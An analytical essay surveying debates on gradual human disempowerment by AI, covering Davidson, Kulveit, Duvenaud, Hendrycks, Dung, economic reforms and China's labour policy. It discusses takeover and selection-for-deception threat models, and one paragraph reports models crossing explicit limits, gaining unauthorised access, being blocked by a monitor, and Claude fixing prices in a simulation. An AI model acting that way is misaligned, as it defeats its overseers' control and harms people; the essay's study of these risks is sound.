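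In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson thinks their story is convincing only if it includes either misaligned AI or a few humans taking power. He accepts that obedient machines could conceivably leave every human powerless, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

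### Why economic drift might not be enough

Davidson expects income to go to the humans who own the machines, and he sees no reason why competition would make them give it up. An owner can compete just as hard by letting an obedient AI make money for him without supervision.

He applies similar reasoning to culture. Machines may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will still choose what to pay for. Those who fall for manipulative content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing.

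Davidson agrees that governments may neglect citizens they no longer need, but he can't see how the leaders themselves would lose power. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose power, and they would have every reason to prevent it. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their machines fought, then take control of whatever the machines had won.

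He also expects a slow process to give people time to respond. Millions of AI researchers, each thinking over 100 times as fast as a human, could spend those years correcting any mild misalignment. He thinks handing decisions to loyal, more competent machines could increase people's effective control.

The argument about leaders is the strongest of these, but it offers little reassurance to anyone else. If a few dozen people ran the world with obedient machines, power would be extremely concentrated.

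### Whom the machines obey

In a reply under Davidson's post, Kulveit asked whom a government's AI would be loyal to. He argued that if it served the institution, officials would end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and he expected both the state and its citizens to fight that change. He also doubted that a few dozen people really control states and large companies today, because the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation.

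Suppose a president orders the AI that runs the tax office not to audit his friends, and it refuses because the law requires an audit. Most citizens would be glad that it disobeyed the most powerful person in the country, but they would be less pleased if it also resisted when parliament changed the law.

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice such a machine's loyalties and change them. Besides the two possibilities that Kulveit describes, a machine could obey the constitution, including the rules by which voters and their representatives can amend it. That would keep humans in charge without making one of them a dictator, but a president who could choose the machine's loyalties might prefer to become a dictator.

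Kulveit also disputed the argument about culture. He wrote that customers' choices are a weak check on culture because culture largely determines what customers want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but, he says, influence even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that humans would own the machines that produced the culture. But a company might tell its machine to hold people's attention, and a perfectly obedient machine would change what the audience wanted in order to do so.

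### Rival states with loyal diplomats

Duvenaud argues that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might still fail to solve collective action problems. He says this depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. His example is a group of states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat.

Suppose two such states decide each year whether their weapons may fire without human approval. The table gives invented values for how well a state does in one year:

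| | The rival keeps human approval | The rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **This state keeps it** | 3 | 0 |
| **This state drops it** | 4 | 1 |

In any single year, each state does better by dropping human approval, so both drop it and get 1 instead of 3. But they face the same choice every year, and Davidson points out that repetition can make cooperation stable. Suppose each state values every year at 90 per cent of the one before, and both keep human approval until one catches the other cheating. Cheating then leaves a state worse off if the other discovers it within ten years, and a loyal AI diplomat could explain this to its leader.

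The agreement breaks down if a state can use a brief advantage to disarm its rival permanently, because it would then get 4 every year and never face punishment. The diplomats would therefore have to verify each other's promises in advance. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the view he opposes, describes why this could be hard. One state's AI would need to inspect the other's code and training data, but the other state would fear that the inspector might pass its secrets back, so neither would let the other's inspector in without first checking it.

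Cleverer diplomats might also be worse at reaching agreements. If a treaty would save two states $100 billion, one diplomat could bind itself to reject any share below $80 billion, hoping to force the other to accept $20 billion. If the other has made the same commitment, they get no treaty. Duvenaud mentions races to make such commitments first. He adds that a state with a less sophisticated diplomat might refuse a complicated deal for fear of eventually losing all its power.

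If the talks fail, a ruinous war may follow, but each leader still has machines that obey him, and the two could end the race by agreeing to stop. People could still end up subordinate even if these machines stay loyal. In Davidson's version of the opposing case, the strongest commitments require handing full military power to an AI. If neither state could overrule that AI, the loyal AI diplomats would have prevented a war by giving a machine control of both armies. The diplomats might also be loyal only to the two leaders, who could agree to help keep each other in office for life.

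### Leaders who give up control knowingly

Leaders might accept such a loss of control if it came late enough. Another of the paper's authors, commenting on Davidson's post, imagined a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power, after which his AI takes over and does as it pleases. Every leader who accepts this deal puts pressure on the rest, because anyone who wants influence later has to survive until then. Davidson replied that this story involves misalignment, since the leader could hand over to an AI that represented his interests. The author disagreed, and feared that people might deliberately build power-seeking machines even if they knew how to build safer ones.

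An obedient AI might even warn a leader of the risk. Suppose it tells him that it can build a successor that will beat his rivals, but that the successor has only a 90 per cent chance of being loyal. He may accept, and may accept again if the next machine makes the same offer. After seven such upgrades, the chance that all seven successors have been loyal is 48 per cent.

How often leaders would face this choice depends on how much keeping an AI loyal puts them at a disadvantage. One defender of the gradual argument imagines two teams that ask their AI systems to gain as much power as possible. One team adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge, and he expects that team to lose. A critic answers that a loyal AI can seek power in exactly the same way and let its humans decide afterwards how to use that power. Keeping them alive would cost very little, since by the critic's estimate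 feeding all of humanity takes about 1 per cent of world output.

The critic also works out what happens if making an AI loyal takes an extra month. Suppose the careful team is equally likely to start anywhere from three months ahead to three months behind. It needs a lead of more than one month, which it has a third of the time. If the extra work succeeds half the time, the team wins with a loyal AI in one case out of six. If loyalty took no extra time, it would win in one case out of two. The extra work greatly reduces the team's chances, but the team has to do it only once. Defenders of the gradual argument expect such work to be needed again as systems improve, in which case careful teams would keep falling behind. Either way, much of the danger comes from machines that are not loyal, as Davidson maintains.

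### Whether competition favours selfish machines

Competition might produce disloyal machines even if nobody set out to build them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution can shape AI as it shapes living things. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ in their traits.
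2. **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones. In biology this happens through inheritance.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants survive and spread more than others.

Commercial AI meets all three conditions for natural selection, because companies build different systems, reuse old methods and data in new ones, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, where Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

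Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it helps its carrier spread at others' expense, whether or not the carrier intends it. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in other birds' nests is selfish in this sense. Similarly, an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law". If the first AI earns more, other companies will copy it. Hendrycks thinks that some developers may build unselfish machines, but that selfish machines will outcompete them.

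*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand, because this reduces human control. This definition is broad enough to include a useful product with a bad side effect, so evidence that selfish AIs were spreading would not show that they were going to take power.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks, accepts that natural selection doesn't require living things. But meeting Lewontin's conditions for natural selection does not determine which traits will spread. Dogs meet them too, and human breeders have made dogs much tamer than wolves. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that where people plan intelligently, even a ruthless market may not favour selfish AI, and that the danger is grave only if machines begin to reproduce without human supervision.

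Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that Hendrycks reaches an extreme conclusion without a formal model. Even in a very simple model, the outcome depends heavily on how many deceptive systems developers correct. Suppose that 20 per cent of AI systems deceive their users, and that companies copy these systems one and a half times as often as honest ones. Without correction, the deceptive share rises to 27 per cent after one generation. If developers find and correct a third of the deceptive copies in every generation, the share instead falls to 18 per cent after the first and gradually approaches zero. If they correct only a fifth, it rises over time and levels off near 40 per cent.

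Developers can overcome selection if their tests catch enough of the bad copies. But the tests also select for systems that are good at passing them. Hendrycks notes that appearing useful can help a product spread, just as being useful can. Developers also have less control over what gets copied as they hand AI research over to AI.

Breeding animals for obedience also mainly protects their owners. People have bred guard dogs that obey their masters and bite strangers. Companies might likewise choose machines that obey them at the expense of customers or neighbours.

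### Processes that nobody steers

In Critch's account, competition could lead to this outcome even if no machine became selfish. In 2021 he used the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that leads to much the same result whoever takes part in it. A loyal AI manager at the hammer factory would face the same choice as the owner, to automate or lose the business. Every machine in Critch and Russell's production web could serve its own company well while people went without what they needed. The remedy has to change the rules for all companies, as an automation tax would.

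Davidson thinks this is feasible because governments can regulate companies and only a few companies lead in AI. Competition between states is the harder case, which again raises the problem of the two diplomats.

Duvenaud offers a bleaker comparison, with monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who faithfully defend their interests, but other humans work only for themselves and grow richer faster, until they can outbid the monkeys for the forest. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land, and paying rent then ruins them. The comparison works only if some humans don't work for any monkey, so Davidson could reply that the machines these humans stand for would be either misaligned or working for a few human owners.

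### Whether honest warnings would be enough

A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues argued that machines would not have to be perfectly loyal to tell people where things were heading. The commenter called this "baseline alignment" and assumed that developers could prevent blatant lying if they wanted to, that nobody would give machines strong property rights before trusting their values, and that there would be no world war. Under these assumptions, owners and politicians would know what their machines were doing and could change course. The commenter asked why a politician wouldn't win an election by promising to stop machines from building gold statues while people starved.

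One of the paper's authors agreed that developers could probably prevent blatant lies, but replied that people can do a lot of harm without lying, by presenting true facts misleadingly or pursuing profit ruthlessly. Knowing about a problem also may not be enough to solve it. A chief executive who discovers that his company is harming people can close the department responsible, but rivals may keep doing the same thing. Another commenter pointed to climate change, which governments have done too little about despite decades of detailed scientific warnings. The first commenter was unconvinced, and asked why the world is so prosperous if people are so bad at coordinating.

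If voters were starving, almost all of them would notice the problem and want to fix it, which is a good answer to fears of absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment is harder to campaign against. A comfortable voter who hears that humans will own only half of all wealth in a century may not care enough to accept slower growth now.

People might also choose machines that don't warn them. Davidson tried to make the best case that gradual disempowerment could happen even with alignment solved. In his scenario, customers and governments prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop offering truthful versions because those make the companies look bad, and the few people who still want the truth control less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but doubts that competition would suppress every warning. Companies need accurate answers wherever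 customers can check them, and their own employees would want truthful systems.

### The argument that does depend on disobedience

The philosopher Leonard Dung's argument for human disempowerment by 2100, the faster route in the opening comparison, requires at least one misaligned system to try to take power and succeed. It would therefore fail if every powerful machine obeyed its designers.

When many developers can build powerful systems, it seems more likely that at least one system will be misaligned. If 20 developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of making their AI loyal, the probability that all of them succeeded would be only 36 per cent. Dung considers it possible but relatively unlikely that loyal machines would restrain a disloyal one, partly because the first developer to succeed would have to be responsible and its AI would have to be able to stop all the others.

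Gradual disempowerment would make a misaligned machine more dangerous, because even a badly misaligned one has a reason to keep people alive while the economy needs human workers. That reason disappears once machines do the work.

In 2026, leading models usually stayed within their instructions, but not reliably. Some crossed explicit limits, and OpenAI twice paused training after its models gained access they were not supposed to have. Rare failures also add up when many agents are working. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, but if each of the company's 30,000 agents took 1,000 actions a day, the monitor would block about 640 actions daily at that rate. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless.

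These failures are stronger evidence for Dung's claim that alignment is difficult than for his claim that misaligned machines will try to take power. For example, Claude was following its instructions to make money when it fixed prices in the simulated vending business.

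## Whether a different economic system would avoid the outcome

Even if machines are perfectly obedient, a factory owner has to keep up with his rivals. Some critics therefore want to change the economic system. Whether that would help depends on what causes the harm. If the cause is private profit, a publicly owned factory would have little reason to replace its workers. If the cause is the pursuit of growth, a society content with what it had could do without the robots. But if the cause is competition of any kind, states would race one another even without private companies.

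### Profit and the survival of the fastest-growing firm

Geoffrey Hinton predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers, which will raise profits and make most people poorer, according to *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026). "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he told the Financial Times in September 2025. When asked whether the industry's huge investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he said he believed they couldn't (Fortune, 2025).

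Hinton predicts that some people will benefit, so his prediction concerns poverty and the concentration of power, not rule by machines. He makes an exception for health care, where he says that if doctors became five times as efficient, people could have five times as much care for the same price. This exception weakens his general claim, because AI companies can make money from extra output as well as from saved wages. AI is more likely to replace workers where customers don't want much more of the product, as with hammers.

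Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, describes how capitalism could remove the rich as well. He assumes that engineers have learned to give machines exactly the goals they intend, and that governments leave as much as possible to markets. Firms grow mainly out of the earnings they keep:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

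Firms that pay out less grow faster, so over time they come to dominate the economy. Wages fall to the minimum a worker needs to survive, or to zero if machines are cheaper. Software replaces senior managers. Payments to owners shrink too, because a firm that pays dividends to people grows more slowly than one that belongs to other firms or has no effective owner. Pueyo compares humans who still draw profits to parasites and doubts that they could last in a competitive economy. Firms would then buy from one another without benefiting anyone.

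This may answer Davidson, who saw no reason why competition would make owners give up their income. But the earnings a firm keeps still belong to its shareholders, who can sell their shares or vote for a dividend later. Under Warren Buffett, the investment company Berkshire Hathaway paid a dividend only once, in 1967, and its shareholders grew rich without losing their votes. The outcome Pueyo describes requires firms that no human owns even indirectly, and a government could refuse to register such firms.

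Pueyo finds some hope in his own scenario because owners and managers, if they stand to lose their places too, have a reason to support change. He doubts that a few minimum rules would be enough and wants to change which firms succeed. One of his tools is the "common good balance sheet", a set of scores for a firm's social and environmental performance that independent auditors would ideally check. Suppose a city buying hammers treats a high-scoring factory's bid as 25 per cent lower than it is. A factory that kept its workers could then win the contract at $20 a hammer, counted as $15, against an automated rival at $16. But the city would pay $4 more for each hammer, money that a city that ignored the scores could spend on something else.

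### Growth as the goal

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, blame growth. They argue that an economy that aims at endless growth will train its AI to pursue growth too, and that a superintelligent AI might come to see people as resources for its own expansion. The first claim is doubtful, because companies train models to follow instructions and please customers, not to raise national income. It is more plausible that the effect is indirect and close to Pueyo's mechanism, with companies that want to grow choosing the machines that help them do it.

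Their alternative comes from post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim at well-being within environmental limits instead of a larger national income, and which includes "degrowth", the programme that Pueyo supports. O'Neill and colleagues recommend replacing maximising with *satisficing*, meeting several separate needs well enough without pushing any of them to an extreme. A machine that had to provide everyone with enough food and housing, within a limit on pollution, seems safer than one that had to maximise output. But if it had to guarantee this for ever, it could always use more resources to make the guarantee more certain.

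They also propose caps on energy and "compute budgets", and they may understate how much a cap could help workers. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income vanishes because compute grows without limit. If a law held compute at three times the capacity of the human workforce, workers would keep a quarter of all income. But lawmakers would have to keep tightening the cap as algorithms improved. If the same computers could do ten times as much work, the workers' share would fall to about 3 per cent. A country that ignored the cap would also have far more machines than one that obeyed it.

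O'Neill and colleagues prefer a job guarantee to a basic income because work gives people a sense of purpose. They propose jobs in fields such as education, mental health and environmental restoration. They would also favour AI tools that people use for particular problems over agents that make decisions for them. Using tools instead of agents would address premise 3 directly, but a firm that did so would still have to compete with firms that used agents.

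### Whether the feared machine is really a corporation

Elon Musk once described an AI that was built to pick strawberries and ended up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang replied that every technology start-up wished it could do the same. He argued that a sensible adult would ask whether more strawberry fields were a good idea. Chiang calls this ability insight and says that corporations lack it. The people who run them may have it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. In his view, technologists had imagined a villain that behaves as they do. He wanted to keep capitalism but have companies practise it differently. He later said that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it, according to the University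 of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

Scott Alexander agreed in his Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that companies and future AI systems might resemble each other, because both can pursue a narrow goal and ignore everything else that people value. He objected to using the resemblance as evidence that the fear of AI is absurd. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, he argued, but that doesn't show that nobody will build one. He also pointed out that the fear did not start in Silicon Valley, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed it before technology billionaires took it up. A commenter added that Chiang's comparison would be evidence against the danger of AI only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes it is harmful.

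Executives race to build superintelligence while warning that it could destroy humanity. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that this lets them pose as indispensable guardians and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is controlled by software. He is right that the word "inevitable" can hide choices that particular companies make. But a warning that benefits executives can still be true. His argument also fits gradual disempowerment less well than a sudden takeover, because gradual disempowerment partly concerns what companies and governments already do to people.

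The analogy between firms and machines is weakest where it ignores the people inside a firm. In 2018 thousands of Google's employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but gave way after employees threatened to leave en masse and Microsoft offered to hire them. O'Sullivan sees this as a victory for profit, but the employees also overruled the people legally in charge, which they could do because the company was worth little without them. If machines had been doing the research, the threat would have been much weaker. Chiang's comparison therefore exaggerates how machine-like companies are today, but it becomes more accurate as they automate.

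### Planning instead of markets

A planned economy would remove the rivalry between hammer factories. A ministry that ran all of them could keep the workers because no competitor could undercut it. Like the monopolist in the layoff model, it would also bear the full cost if it fired workers and they stopped spending.

Critics of planning have long argued that no government could do the calculations it requires. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI might remove this obstacle, with machines working out a range of policies and citizens choosing among them by direct democracy. But the economist Friedrich Hayek also objected that much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A planner doesn't know how much a carpenter would give up for a better handle until the carpenter has to choose. Machines could learn more about such preferences by watching everyone closely, but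 this would give whoever controlled the machines a great deal of power.

The vote might also become a formality. If the machines offered five plans, each covering ten million products, voters could compare the main features, but the machines would have decided nearly everything else, much as the purchasing software did for the manager who clicked "approve". Unlike a hospital, which can change suppliers if it dislikes its software, a country with a single planning system would have no alternative.

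Economic planning also does not end rivalry between states. The Soviet Union had almost no private industry, yet it spent decades in an arms race with the United States. That rivalry led it to build Perimeter in the 1980s, a system that could transmit the order for a nuclear strike even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers considered making the system fully automatic, which would have let a machine decide whether to launch, but they left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

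### China's mixture of pressure and protection

China's government directs investment much more than most others do, so China offers a partial test of whether a powerful state would slow the replacement of workers. The test is only partial because private companies compete fiercely in China, unlike in a Soviet-style planned economy.

So far China's government has mostly pushed for more AI. The Indian Express' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs, rejuvenate economy* describes the five-year plan presented in March 2026. The government hopes AI will create jobs and offset slowing growth and an ageing workforce, with about 300 million people due to retire within a decade. One analyst said that adopting AI appeared to matter more to the government than preventing job losses. Executives at two state-owned companies expected AI to bring huge restructuring, although such employers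 are known for secure jobs. The pressure to automate evidently reaches publicly owned firms too. Pak's (2026) *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* also traces the push to the country's top leaders.

The courts have been more protective. In Hangzhou, a worker named Zhou checked the output of AI models until his employer automated the job. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and fired him when he refused it. *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers* (Thubron) reports that Zhou won in arbitration and then in two courts. The judges held that automation was the company's own choice, not an outside event that made it impossible to continue his contract. The owner of the hammer factory might answer that his rivals had left him no choice. Semafor's *Chinese court says AI displacement is no excuse for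 firings* (2026) reports that legal scholars called the decision a landmark. Companies may still reorganise around AI if they negotiate, retrain people and offer them reasonable posts, and the ruling does little for people who never get hired.

*China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks*, in Global Times, reports that the Chinese government published guidelines in October with 18 tasks, including better monitoring of the risks to employment. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, describes an "unemployment buffer period", during which a company that adopts AI on a large scale would warn affected workers and help them retrain or find other jobs. The guidelines also ask officials to be cautious about AI in industries that employ many people, and to prioritise its use in jobs that are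 dangerous or hard to fill. Companies are only encouraged to adopt the buffer period, so its effect will depend on how hard local officials press them.

China's example shows that a state can have its own reasons to automate, whatever private owners want, and that it can soften the effects when it chooses. The example is weaker evidence about full planning, because Chinese companies still compete with one another and with foreign ones.

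### Public and cooperative ownership

O'Neill and colleagues suggest turning the leading AI companies into non-profits, nationalising AI development, or creating an international laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre that its member states fund and govern together. O'Sullivan suggests public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources. A public owner could refuse profitable but harmful uses, and a single national laboratory would have no domestic rival.

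The danger of government ownership is that the government would have both the machines and the income from them. It would be like a state that lives on oil revenue, except that the revenue would never run out. A president who controlled the only large computers in the country would also be harder to remove than one who had to bargain with several companies. An international laboratory like CERN would divide this control among governments. But a member of an AI laboratory might gain a military advantage from running a secret project of its own, whereas CERN's members gain none from discovering a new particle.

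Non-profit status does not guarantee human control either, because the firms without effective owners that Pueyo fears would technically be non-profits. Human control depends on whether identifiable people can dismiss the board and have a reason to do so.

If workers owned their firms, the gains from automation would be spread more widely, but the firms would still have a reason to automate. The hammer factory's fifty workers, as joint owners, could buy the robots and live on the profits instead of losing their incomes. They would still have to match their rivals' prices, however, and they might never hire anyone again, in which case their neighbours' children would need some other source of income.

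### Bargaining over data

AI companies still need what people write, record and discover. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their data and let trusted representatives negotiate how AI companies may use it.

Pooling matters because a single supplier has almost no bargaining power. Suppose a thousand newspaper archives would together make a model worth $1 billion more, but adding any one archive to the rest would add only $50,000, because the others cover the same events. A company that negotiates with each newspaper separately need not pay more than $50 million in total. If the newspapers can all refuse together, they can ask for a large part of the billion.

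Vincent and colleagues fear that without such bargaining, the benefits of information will go to whoever has the most capital to exploit it. The extreme case is what they call a "capital singularity", in which one or a few owners hold nearly all financial and market power. Investors might earn the most by pooling their money and letting a few human or AI agents decide how to use it. If those agents were AIs, the concentrated power would pass to machines. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation or public ownership alone could prevent this concentration, because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. Freely available models might not help enough either, since the best models may stay ahead of them and people need capital to profit from any model.

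Vincent and colleagues' proposal has an advantage over a basic income because it gives people something to withhold. But newspapers that agree on a price may break competition law, so the researchers want governments to explicitly permit such agreements. They concede that collective action by workers could create a "labor cartel", which would also be unhealthy for markets. For example, a guild of established writers might demand terms that shut out newcomers.

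The bargaining power would also last only as long as AI companies needed fresh human data. They have already copied much of what people have published, and some systems learn without human examples. AlphaGo Zero became the world's best Go player by playing against itself. Data about people's changing wishes and circumstances might stay valuable for longer, but only to companies that still wanted people as customers.

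### A single world authority

None of these reforms stops states from competing with one another. Bostrom's singleton would, because it would have the final say everywhere. It could enforce a cap on compute or an automation tax, and companies could not escape either by moving abroad. Bostrom thinks it could still allow many independent communities, as long as it could settle the problems they could not solve separately.

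A mistake by a world authority would be much harder to correct than a mistake by one country. In 1989 tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and millions more could see on West German television that people lived better there. The exodus helped to bring down the East German government. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than earlier dictatorships, partly because people would have no successful neighbours to compare it with. A world authority might also need machines to monitor every large computer. If it came to depend on those machines and could not replace them, ending the competition would have brought humans under the control of machines.

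States can solve some shared problems without a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker with authority over the whole world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the treaty restricted trade in them with countries that did not join. That was easier than limiting AI would be, because industry found substitutes and cheating brought no military advantage. A treaty might still work for a narrow danger where governments could verify compliance, such as weapons that fire without human approval. But countries would remain free to compete in making ordinary goods such as hammers, and factory owners would still have a reason to replace workers.
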